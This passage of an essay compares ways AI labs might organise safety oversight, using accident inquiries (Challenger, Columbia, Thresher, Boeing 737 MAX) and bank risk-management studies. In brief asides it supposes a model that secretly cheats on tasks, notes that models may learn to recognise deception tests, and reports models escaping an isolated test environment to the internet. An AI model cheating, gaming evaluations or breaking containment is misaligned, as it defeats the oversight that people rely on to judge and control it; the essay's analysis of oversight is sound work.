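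The poor result on clear warnings depends on nobody else stopping the launch. If the research division kept using its power to delay, it would hold back the 50% model on its own, and the expected loss would fall to 10. The office makes the result worse in this example only if researchers see an obvious danger and leave it to the office, which is Elon Musk's complaint about safety departments.

### Would the office know enough?

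Critics of separation can say that a 50% detection rate is optimistic, because researchers will tell an independent office as little as they can. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this problem for company directors, who both advise and monitor the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also closer monitoring. Because independent directors monitor more strictly, the chief executive may tell them less, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier board. A head of research deciding whether to tell the safety office about an odd result faces much the same choice.

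A separate safety office depends less on what researchers volunteer if it can open training logs and run old checkpoints on its own chips, though it will still miss what nobody wrote down. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a model that predicts friendly corporate boards where the chief executive knows far more than the directors, and less friendly ones where directors can easily get information.

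An office that relies on the research division's own summaries has a different weakness. If the head of safety has read only the slides that the chief executive has also seen, she adds very little, however independent she is. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who can consult either an adviser with similar aims but poor information or a more biased adviser who knows more. The first adviser's information may be imprecise, or it may largely repeat what the leader already knows. They find that neither adviser is always the better choice.

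### Box-ticking and excess caution

Staff who don't understand a model well may only check the paperwork. They confirm that a test took place and that someone signed the report, without asking whether the test could have found a problem. Developers soon learn what to write on the forms to satisfy them.

A separate safety office is rigid partly because its work is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that rigid bureaucratic rules can be a sensible response when an employer can't measure and reward performance well. A rule that no model ships without a completed cyber test is crude, but it stops a hurried manager from skipping the test. If the lab rewards the office for the number of reviews it completes, the office has a reason to neglect curiosity about new dangers, which is harder to count, just as teachers paid by test scores have a reason to neglect what the tests don't measure.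 Fixed salaries help, and so does hiring people who could have built the model themselves, though they are expensive and the research division wants them too.

Excess caution is a harder objection to answer, because the incentives that make a safety office independent also give it little reason to avoid delay. It gets blamed when a launch goes badly but gets little credit when one goes well. In the example, the office stops models at a 3% risk when the company should accept anything up to 10%. Some of the models it stops would have done good, such as finding software flaws before criminals did.

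The company could make the office feel more of the loss from delay, for instance by counting needless stops in the appraisal of the office's head. If the office felt the full loss of 10, it would stop launches only above 10%, as the company should, and the loss from false alarms at 5% would be 5, the same as in the merged lab. But if the company pushes this too far, the office starts to think like the research division. Leaving the decision to someone else avoids that problem, because a one-sided advocate can't do much damage if a more balanced judge hears both cases.

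Whether 2% is too cautious also depends on whose losses count. The 100 is only the company's loss. If the same harm also costs outsiders 400, the total is 500, and a delay costing 10 is worth it when the chance of harm is above 2%, which is the threshold the office already uses. The company's own threshold of 10% would then be reckless from the public's point of view.

### Easy to cut, easy to ignore

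One objection to a separate team is that a single decision can remove it, because it has its own name, leader and budget line. TNW's list of OpenAI's disbanded teams supports this objection. If safety staff are spread through the research division, there is no single team to remove.

A lab can still lose safety researchers in less visible ways, as OpenAI did in 2024 when, by Daniel Kokotajlo's account, many of its AGI safety researchers left. When a lab closes a named team, reporters call and the company has to explain itself, but probably nobody outside hears when a research manager moves three evaluators to product work.

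The more serious danger is that a separate safety office will be ignored, because a company can easily keep an office whose advice it doesn't follow. Banks employed risk managers before the financial crisis, but Landier, Sraer and Thesmar write in *Financial Risk Management* that risk management failed to make banks set aside enough capital against the risks their traders took. The NASA accident inquiries and the Boeing investigations also deal with warnings. A lab can make the office more awkward to ignore by requiring anyone who overrules it to do so in writing, with a copy to the board.

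Even a separate safety office helps only if somebody at the top wants to know what it finds. The economic models all assume an owner or decision-maker who would act on good information but has trouble getting it. When Jan Leike and David Robinson left OpenAI, they complained instead that the company put products or speed first. A chief executive who is raising money on the promise of the next model may feel as little of the harm as the head of research does. A safety office that reports to such a person faces the same incentives as it would inside the research division, and it will need either the power to stop a launch itself or a way to reach someone who doesn't share those incentives.

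## What do accident inquiries in spaceflight, submarines and aviation show?

Economic theory predicts how safety staff will behave when their pay and information come from the people they check, and accident investigators can find out how such staff actually behaved by questioning witnesses and reading internal documents. The investigators of two space shuttle disasters and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes all criticised arrangements that made safety staff dependent on the people they checked. The second shuttle inquiry cited the US Navy's submarine programme as a better model. But the evidence from these inquiries is more mixed than their recommendations, and AI labs differ from shipyards in ways that limit what they can copy from the submarine programme.

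### Challenger: nobody invited the safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued in a teleconference that the weather would be too cold for the seals. Managers at the company and at NASA went ahead with the launch anyway.

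The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. In its chapter on them, "The Silent Safety Program", the commission reported that nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference before the launch, and that none of them sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

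NASA's safety staff had little independence. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the managers who prepared the shuttle for launch. At headquarters, NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

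A working safety office might have noticed that problems with the shuttle's O-ring seals were becoming more common. On the first nine flights, engineers found one problem with the O-rings in the joints that later failed on Challenger. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, they found damage or leaking gas on more than half. Marshall's quality director, Wiley Bunn, testified that his staff had the figures but never put them together. He said that when you do, "the data just jumps off the page at you".

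A safety test probably caused the damage. Technicians pumped gas into the joints to check for leaks, and when they doubled the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, the gas sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. Hot gas could then reach the O-rings through these holes at ignition. In 1985, managers told the head of NASA's spaceflight office that the higher pressure was the remedy.

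But the Rogers Commission also described failures that had little to do with reporting lines. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report most safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. The director of safety in Houston had submitted the change to simplify the paperwork. A more independent director could have made the same mistake. NASA also had an outside safety panel, which Congress had set up after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The commission found no sign that the panel had looked at the details of the booster joint.

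Marshall's safety staff also shrank as the number of flights rose, apparently because managers thought a shuttle in routine service needed less checking. A well-staffed office might have spotted the trend even under the same boss, and full independence might not have helped an office with two part-time shuttle specialists. The commission criticised both the staff cuts and the reporting lines, and one accident can't show which mattered more.

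### Columbia: safety staff in the room

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, and be independent of the programmes. NASA created an office that July. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office's head never received that authority, and safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. Government auditors pointed out this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

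On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and spent much of the mission trying to find out how serious it was.

By then, a programme would "buy" safety work from a centre's safety office, so the programme's budget determined how much checking it received. The shuttle's programme manager, who was responsible for its safety, had a safety staff of one. Another manager held four posts that spanned the programme, the Johnson Space Center and headquarters. He organised a safety review for headquarters before each launch, in which he reviewed some of his own work.

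Unlike in 1986, safety staff attended the key meetings during Columbia's last mission. They sat with the engineers who analysed the foam strike and on the team that managed the mission, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were largely silent. The Board said this was because they depended on the programme for money and lacked their own analysts. They could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the other side almost always knew more.

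The engineers who worried about the wing asked for pictures of it in orbit. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown it. They relied on a computer model, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects used to calibrate the model. The mission's managers heard only a three-minute version of the engineers' 40-minute briefing. The board thought managers should have had to show that Columbia was safe, rather than engineers having to show that it was in danger.

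One of the board's findings supports integration. NASA had separated its system safety engineers, who study how a whole vehicle might fail, from mainstream engineering, and they had too little power to influence the design. They worked separately but were not independent. An AI lab could end up in the same position if it moved evaluators out of the research division but left that division in control of their computing budget.

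### Who may waive a requirement?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended giving headquarters direct control of shuttle safety staff and their funding. But its main proposal was an independent technical authority, a body of engineers who would be responsible for the technical requirements and who alone could allow exceptions to them. These engineers would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for themselves that the shuttle was ready to fly. Headquarters would pay them, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

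Exceptions mattered because NASA granted so many. The shuttle had 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and NASA had issued waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins" (Warwick, FlightGlobal).

A technical authority of this kind differs from a safety office that inspects other people's work. The board admired Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, partly because it made the engineers who understood the reactors and set the requirements responsible for safety, instead of a separate group of overseers. Other people handled schedules.

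In the invented lab with a launch in ten days, managers could argue over whether eight successes in twenty counted as "reliably". A technical authority would have set the threshold before the test. The head of research could still ask for an exception, but someone with no stake in the launch date would make and sign the decision.

NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, who by 2005 was delegating it to senior engineers with formal warrants for particular subjects. Michael Griffin became administrator that year and soon changed the scheme so that the authority ran mainly through the engineering directors of the field centres, who were outside the programme managers' chain of command. The warrant holders had been a small group of approvers above the engineering departments, and Griffin wanted the departments themselves to be strong enough to balance the programmes. His revision brought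 the authority closer to daily engineering work without putting it under the people responsible for the schedule.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. That is weak evidence for either version of the technical authority, because NASA had also flown 87 successful missions between Challenger and Columbia with the safety organisation that the board later condemned.

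### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. But their idea of an acceptable risk had changed over several years. She called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually come to accept warning signs as routine.

It begins when a part is damaged in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers investigate, conclude that a margin of safety remains, and approve the next flight. The flight succeeds, so engineers now have experience of flying with that damage. When somewhat worse damage appears, it looks only slightly different from what they have already accepted. Each decision can be reasonable given the one before it.

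The Rogers Commission found that NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the problem with the booster seals, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as "an acceptable flight risk". In early 1985 engineers predicted that gas would erode the main seal in one type of joint by at most 0.070 inches. That spring they measured 0.171 inches, more than twice as much. Marshall formally restricted the next six launches because of the erosion but did not tell anyone higher up, and all six went ahead.

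Foam had been hitting shuttles for two decades before the Columbia accident. Because every damaged shuttle had returned safely, managers came to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. After foam hit a booster in October 2002, they approved the next flight. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of its mission management team called the rationale for that approval "lousy" in an email.

Reorganising would not necessarily stop this process. A fully independent safety officer who joined NASA in 2000 would have read the same reports of safe landings and might have drawn the same conclusion. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which consulted Vaughan, warned that an organisation's culture can outlast reorganisations and changes of staff. An AI lab could drift in the same way. Suppose one model secretly cheats in 1% of its tasks and does no visible harm after release. If the next model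 cheats in 2%, an evaluator may report a small increase, though she might have asked for a delay if she had not seen the earlier figure.

However, NASA never gave its safety office the authority and money that the Rogers Commission had asked for, so Columbia tested only a half-finished reform and doesn't prove that independence would have failed. It is fair to conclude that the old behaviour can persist even when a safety office has an impressive title and a direct line to the top. We don't know whether the full reform would have changed it.

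Some organisations deliberately work against the drift. According to the board, Naval Reactors insists on hearing minority opinions, and when nobody disagrees, its managers have to look for objections themselves. It also records the reason for every technical requirement, so that later engineers can see what they would lose by waiving it. Its director serves for at least eight years, which is far more continuity than OpenAI's preparedness team has had.

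### Thresher and the Navy's split of authority

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. Investigators never established the exact cause. Sullivan (2003) told a committee of Congress, in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

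Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this type. On its last visit to the shipyard, workers inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, on the condition that the inspection not delay the vessel. About 14% of those were below standard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The test worked, but the yard examined only a small share of the joints in order to stay on schedule.

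Builders held the Thresher's nuclear plant to exacting tolerances. According to *What Sank The Thresher?* in Invention & Technology, the president of the court of inquiry told Congress that workers treated the design criteria for the rest of the submarine as goals rather than requirements. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship engineering command, has since acknowledged that the Navy had no proper guide to submarine safety at the time.

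Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to ensure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the vessel can recover from flooding. Sullivan explained that SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. The programme manager manages cost, schedule and performance. The technical authority sets the requirements and approves any exceptions. The safety and quality assurance office audits everyone's compliance, including contractors'.

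Before a new submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents a file of evidence to a senior official, who certifies the vessel. Representatives of the other two offices must attend and agree, and any of the three offices can stop the process until a problem is resolved. The file contains signed records of materials, welds and tests. If a record is missing, the official cannot certify that work, even if it was done well.

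Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified in October 2003, but it had lost only one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. The Navy had never lost a submarine with a SUBSAFE certificate. Scorpion did not have one, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have addressed.

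These numbers are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of splitting authority. The earlier period includes decades of much more primitive submarines, and after losing Thresher the Navy improved its designs, materials and training at the same time. SUBSAFE audits began in 1963, and the Navy went 22 years without losing a certified submarine before the independent safety office began in September 1985.

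The new office's audits soon found violations. A group of senior engineers then reviewed the whole programme, which Challenger had made more urgent. They found that past success had made people complacent and that staff were again beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. In this case, independent auditors helped an organisation notice that it was becoming lax before anyone died.

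The office is less separate than its name suggests, because it belongs to the Navy's undersea warfare directorate, whose head also certifies submarines after major maintenance. But it does not report to the manager who is trying to finish a particular submarine on time, and that manager can't proceed without the office's agreement.

### Boeing: paid by the company, acting for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor and had not told most pilots that it existed.

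The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, do some of its checks on whether a new aircraft's design meets the regulations. Boeing pays these employees, but they act with the FAA's authority. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, called this "conflicted representation".

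In 2013 one representative agreed with Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA and extra training for pilots. In 2016 a representative asked colleagues at Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or if its sensor gave false readings, both of which happened in the crashes. His colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

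The second case complicates both sides of the argument about AI labs. Someone close to the design found the fatal weaknesses more than two years before the first crash, as supporters of integration would expect. But he raised them only with colleagues who had an aircraft to deliver, and the regulator he represented never heard of them. Boeing might have lost his insight if it had moved him to a distant office, but he needed a way to report it outside the company.

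In a 2016 survey, 39% of Boeing's authorised representatives said they had at times felt "undue pressure" from management, according to Jalopnik's *Boeing's 'Culture Of Concealment' Led To 737 Max Crashes, Congressional Report Says*. This suggests that the problem was common, though the figure doesn't show how often the pressure changed a decision.

FAA specialists had trouble too, because working for the government protected them from Boeing's managers but not from their own. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented cases in which specialists judged a Boeing design unsafe and FAA managers overruled them at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety organisation, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues kept quiet.

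Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it reads like a prosecutor's case. The Boeing emails and meeting notes it cites are stronger evidence than its general remarks about Boeing's culture.

In autumn 2019, Boeing decided that its engineers would report to the company's chief engineer instead of the heads of the business units that sold the aircraft. It also created a product safety group and chose Beth Pasztor to lead it. She had been in charge of the authorised representatives during the development of the 737 MAX.

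In February 2024, more than four years after Boeing changed whom its engineering representatives reported to, an expert panel convened by the FAA reported on the results. It found that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the representatives or punish them, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through decisions about whom to furlough first. The panel also found that senior managers and the rest of the workforce had very different impressions of the company's safety culture.

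The month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door opening had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted its bolts. Changing who design engineers report to could do little to prevent such a mistake.

### Inquiries only see the failures

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so investigators rarely examine organisations where nothing went wrong. This can make a common arrangement look dangerous. Suppose 80 organisations have dependent safety staff, 20 have independent ones, and 5% of each group suffer a disaster. Investigators would find dependent staff in four of the five disasters, even though the reporting line had made no difference.

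NASA's safety arrangements worked during Apollo, even though its safety offices were not independent. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the human spaceflight programme paid for those offices from the 1967 fire until the Challenger accident, a period that includes all the Moon landings. The Rogers Commission praised the thoroughness of the Apollo programme's safety work. Apollo had far more money and attention than the shuttle, which may have made up for its safety staff's lack of independence.

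Accident inquiries also miss separate safety offices whose failures didn't lead to an accident. Nobody appoints a commission when an office blocks a harmless design or spends a year on pointless paperwork. An office that misses a danger may go unnoticed for years if luck prevents an accident.

The board also looked for successes, but it chose three organisations because of their good records, and all three had independent checks. One was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies rockets for the US Air Force and isn't responsible for their cost or schedule. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this verification and 14.6% for commercial launches. Even these rates are hard to compare, because the Air Force and commercial customers may have flown different rockets and spent very different amounts preparing them.

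### How far does the comparison with AI go?

David Robinson's advice to copy nuclear power plants, which Constantin reported, is easiest to follow where engineers already know what counts as a safe result. For example, a SUBSAFE auditor can check a weld against a written standard. Nobody has a comparable standard for whether a model will deceive its users, and evaluators still disagree about which tests would reveal deception.

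The Navy wrote its first safety criterion eight months after Thresher sank and changed it 37 times in the next 11 years. An AI lab could also begin with crude requirements and improve them. But the Navy already understood pressure, metal and flooding, and its engineers could test whether a redesigned joint was stronger. If a lab tightens its test for deception and the next model passes, the model may only have become better at recognising tests.

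Written requirements can also be wrong. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that a pilot would react within four seconds if the MCAS software activated by mistake, but one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about this and did not do so. The formal checks worked poorly for MCAS, which is a closer parallel to an AI model than a leaking pipe is because it was new software that behaved in ways its users didn't expect.

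Some of a lab's safety work resembles submarine engineering. When OpenAI's models reached the internet from a supposedly isolated test in July 2026, they broke a requirement that anyone could have written down in advance. An auditor can check whether a test environment is closed, whether monitoring is switched on, and whether the required evaluations were run. SUBSAFE also has one narrow purpose, and other programmes handle fires, weapons and reactors. A lab might do well to start with containment and give someone outside the research division the authority to stop a test until the records are complete.

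The comparison fits alignment research much less well. Inspecting a submarine's pipes doesn't make it faster, so the Navy loses little by keeping inspectors apart from the people who build it. A lab would lose much more by separating its alignment researchers from the people who build its models, because alignment methods become part of the model.

AI labs also move faster than these industries, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. A submarine or an airliner takes years to build and certify, while AI labs release new models every few months. But the shuttle flew nine times in 1985, and Challenger took off ten days after the previous mission landed. Engineers had found seal damage on that mission but had not yet entered it in the problem-tracking system. The Rogers Commission concluded that a programme that cannot deal with such problems before its next flight is either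 moving too fast or needs a quicker safety organisation. A lab faces the same choice if its evaluators are still studying one model when the next is ready.

The lesson about funding applies to any technology. Even if nobody can yet define a safe model, a lab can pay evaluators from a budget that the head of research cannot cut, and have someone else decide their raises. NASA's experience suggests that the budget should also cover computing power and analysts for the evaluators, who may otherwise attend every launch meeting without any analysis of their own to contribute.

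The lesson about authority also applies to AI labs, since a lab can decide before a test who may stop a launch and who may grant an exception. But that authority is harder to use without agreed requirements. A Navy auditor who stops a certification can point to a missing signature, while a head of safety who stops a launch will often have only an ambiguous test result and her own judgement, so a chief executive can overrule her without openly breaking a rule.

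## What have studies of banks and technology firms found?

Researchers who study banks can compare those that lost heavily in a crisis with those that didn't, whereas accident investigators start from a disaster. Banks also face a conflict like the one in AI labs. Traders make money by taking risks, and a separate staff tries to keep those risks within limits. At many banks, a chief risk officer leads that staff and is responsible for risk across the whole company.

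### Banks with stronger risk management

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large US banking groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank every year on six facts from its public filings. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether any independent director on it had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

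The study measured large losses by averaging how far each bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For a typical bank, this was 4.7%. Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a bank one standard deviation higher on the score (a fairly ordinary gap between two banks) had falls that were 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method, or about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%.

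The difference is modest, and some banks did not fit the pattern. Before the crisis, Wells Fargo scored 1.27 and Citigroup 0.48, against an average of about 0.67. But Wachovia, which nearly collapsed in 2008 before Wells Fargo bought it, also scored above average, at 0.83.

By 2007, 97% of the banks had a chief risk officer, so having one can't by itself explain why some banks did better than others. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the score into two parts, smaller falls during the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee, and higher profits with a well-paid risk officer. Neither part alone reproduced all the results.

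The main weakness of the bank studies is that banks choose their own controls. A cautious bank may pay its risk officer well and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer might have made no difference. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that lost heavily in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker controls than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster.

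Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture. The link between strong controls and smaller losses remained. It also remained when they predicted each bank's score from changes that other banks of similar size had made after 1998, which the bank itself had not chosen. They concede that a bank may become more cautious and strengthen its controls at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether the controls reduced the losses.

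### Does it matter whom the risk officer reports to?

The score did not include whom the chief risk officer reports to, which is closer to the question AI labs are debating. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected data on 372 US banks and could determine the reporting line for 85 of the larger ones. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had a different arrangement or no such officer.

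The average bank in this group lost about 26% of its share value between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other features, the researchers found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the others. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Profits followed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the risk officer and the chief executive should have equal rank and ideally both report to the board.

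These differences are very large, but they come from only thirteen banks. If two or three of the seven had stayed out of risky mortgages for some unrelated reason, much of the gap could disappear. The researchers acknowledge that features they could not measure might explain the results, and that they had no good way to correct for this. One researcher, Gabriele Sabato, worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he had a professional interest in the standing of risk officers.

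In the same study, having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, but frequent committee meetings were associated with better ones. On the study's main estimates, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year before the bank did better than one without a committee, but the average was about four. Banks with more independent directors also did no better, and in some tests they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to earn more for shareholders before the crisis. A safety team that reports to an AI lab's board may also gain little if the directors are as eager for the next launch as the chief executive is.

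### Risk officers and risky derivatives

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that banks could take on more risk after appointing a chief risk officer. They studied 157 of the largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Kim Pernell held a research chair. After banks appointed risk officers, they held more new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bundle of mortgages.

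The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the risk officers themselves wanted the highest profit for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed a good way to get it. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said risk officers "rebranded themselves" and sought to shrink the financial cushions banks kept as a margin for error. The officers used derivatives to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed.

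A head of safety at an AI lab could make a similar shift. She might win the executives' trust by showing them how to launch each model just below the safety framework's limit, instead of asking whether that limit leaves enough margin. She might do this without any pressure, because it would be the easiest way to look useful.

The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. When a bank has just hired a risk officer, its other managers may feel that risk has been dealt with and become less careful. Elon Musk made much the same complaint about safety departments, and this study supports it better than his own examples did.

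But Pernell and her colleagues measured banks' use of derivatives rather than their losses, and a bank can also use derivatives to protect itself. Causation may also run the other way, because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management, which fits that explanation.

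### When the law required a risk officer

The US Congress unintentionally created a better test when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the crisis. The act required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Some banks already had both, while others had to create them whether or not they were cautious.

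Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They measured each bank's risk by how much its share price moved from day to day and how far it fell on the worst days. They first compared banks that the law had forced to change with banks that had complied before it passed. They then compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it, since a bank with $11 billion in assets probably resembles one with $9 billion in most other ways.

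Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but neither comparison showed that a risk committee reduced it. The first comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk, and the second found no effect. A later version of the study appeared in the Journal of Banking & Finance in January 2024.

Of the four studies, this one best separates the effects of having the post or the committee from banks' reasons for choosing to have them, but it tests only whether a bank had either one. The researchers could not tell from public documents whether a risk officer had the right expertise or even reported to the people the law specified. A bank that objects to the requirement can fill the post with someone it intends to ignore. Banks also had almost five years to comply, and many other new rules took effect during that time, which could have hidden a small benefit.

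### Why do the bank studies disagree?

The studies look less contradictory once one compares what the researchers measured.

| Study | Banks | What they measured about risk staff | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 | Risk officer's rank and pay, and the board committee's experience and activity | Stronger risk management went with smaller losses |
| Aebi and colleagues | 85 with a known reporting line | Whether the risk officer reported to the board or the chief executive | Reporting to the board went with better crisis returns |
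| Pernell and colleagues | 157 | Whether the bank had appointed a risk officer | Appointments went with more complex derivatives |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 | Whether the law made the bank add a risk officer or committee | No reduction in risk from either |

The two favourable studies measured how much power or access the risk staff had, while the two unfavourable ones measured only whether there were any. A risk officer may need power to restrain traders, and without it may only reassure them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a risk officer.

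The two favourable studies are also the most vulnerable to selection bias, because banks chose for themselves whether to give their risk officers high pay and a direct line to the board. If well-run banks are more likely to do this, the officers may get credit for the effects of good management elsewhere in the bank.

Risk officers with the same title also do different jobs. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of their role in banks, describes some who wanted to be influential expert advisers on important business decisions and others who wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged its performance. Managers can overrule an adviser every time without anyone outside noticing, but a trader whose results depend on a risk measure has to pay attention to it.

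The evidence from banks gives some support for giving an AI lab's safety function high rank and access to the board, but very little for just creating a new title. The comparison is limited because a bank can estimate many of its risks from years of prices, while a lab has much less data on how its models cause harm. The bank studies also mostly measured harm by losses to shareholders, and the people harmed by a lab's models may not own any of its shares.

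### What responsible-AI staff said about their work

Researchers who study technology companies have mostly interviewed staff instead of comparing results across firms. These staff worked on responsible AI or AI ethics, which covers problems such as bias and unfair treatment. Unlike bank filings, interviews can show how an objection fails inside a company.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed people who worked on responsible AI at major companies that develop or use AI. They asked which structures helped or hindered the work, which ones people hoped for, and what it would take to get there. The researchers worked for Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI. Their inside knowledge of the industry probably helped them ask good questions, but their jobs also gave them a stake in how companies see such work.

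*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another interview-based study, reports that companies' ethics policies had little reliable effect on daily work or products. The companies put products and their performance figures first, and ethics staff, who lacked formal authority, had to rely on personal influence. The study calls these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to win support for the work alone.

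Ethics staff without formal authority depend on persuasion, whether they work in a central office or inside a product team. Someone in a central office may hear of a new feature late and cannot make the product team wait for a test. Working inside the team means needing the goodwill of a manager whose performance figures depend on the launch.

Staff who depend on personal influence are also especially vulnerable to reorganisations, because they have to win the trust of each new product lead. A written right to delay a launch stays in force when managers change.

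*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* found that objecting was risky for employees. When a company has no agreed procedure for raising problems, colleagues can treat an objection as one employee's personal campaign. The study found that the risk could be greater for staff from marginalised backgrounds, though companies often say their ethics programmes protect them.

The interviews mainly record one side. A product manager might say that some objections were vague, late or wrong, and the researchers could not check what would have happened if the company had acted on them. Frustrated people may also be more willing to be interviewed.

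Both studies also came before the leading labs published their safety frameworks. An evaluator who can point to a written threshold for cyberattack skills has more formal support than ethics staff had in 2020 or 2023, though she may still depend on goodwill for access and chips.

### Why has nobody compared AI labs?

No study appears to have compared AI labs to see whether the way they organise safety work is related to how safe their models are. Such a study would provide the most direct evidence on whether to merge safety teams with research, but it would be very hard to do.

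There are too few labs. Take six of them, three merged and three separate, and suppose that three of the six have a serious incident. If structure makes no difference, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that all three incidents happen at the merged labs:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{6}{3}} = \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

Even if all three incidents happened at merged labs, the result would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If one happened at a separate lab instead, the evidence would be almost worthless, because chance alone would put at least two of the three at merged labs half the time. Aebi and colleagues started with hundreds of banks and still had only thirteen with the two reporting lines they most wanted to compare.

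The labs also differ in much more than structure. A lab with the most capable models will probably encounter new dangers first, however it organises its staff. A lab founded out of concern about AI risk may attract more careful researchers, who would be careful under either structure.

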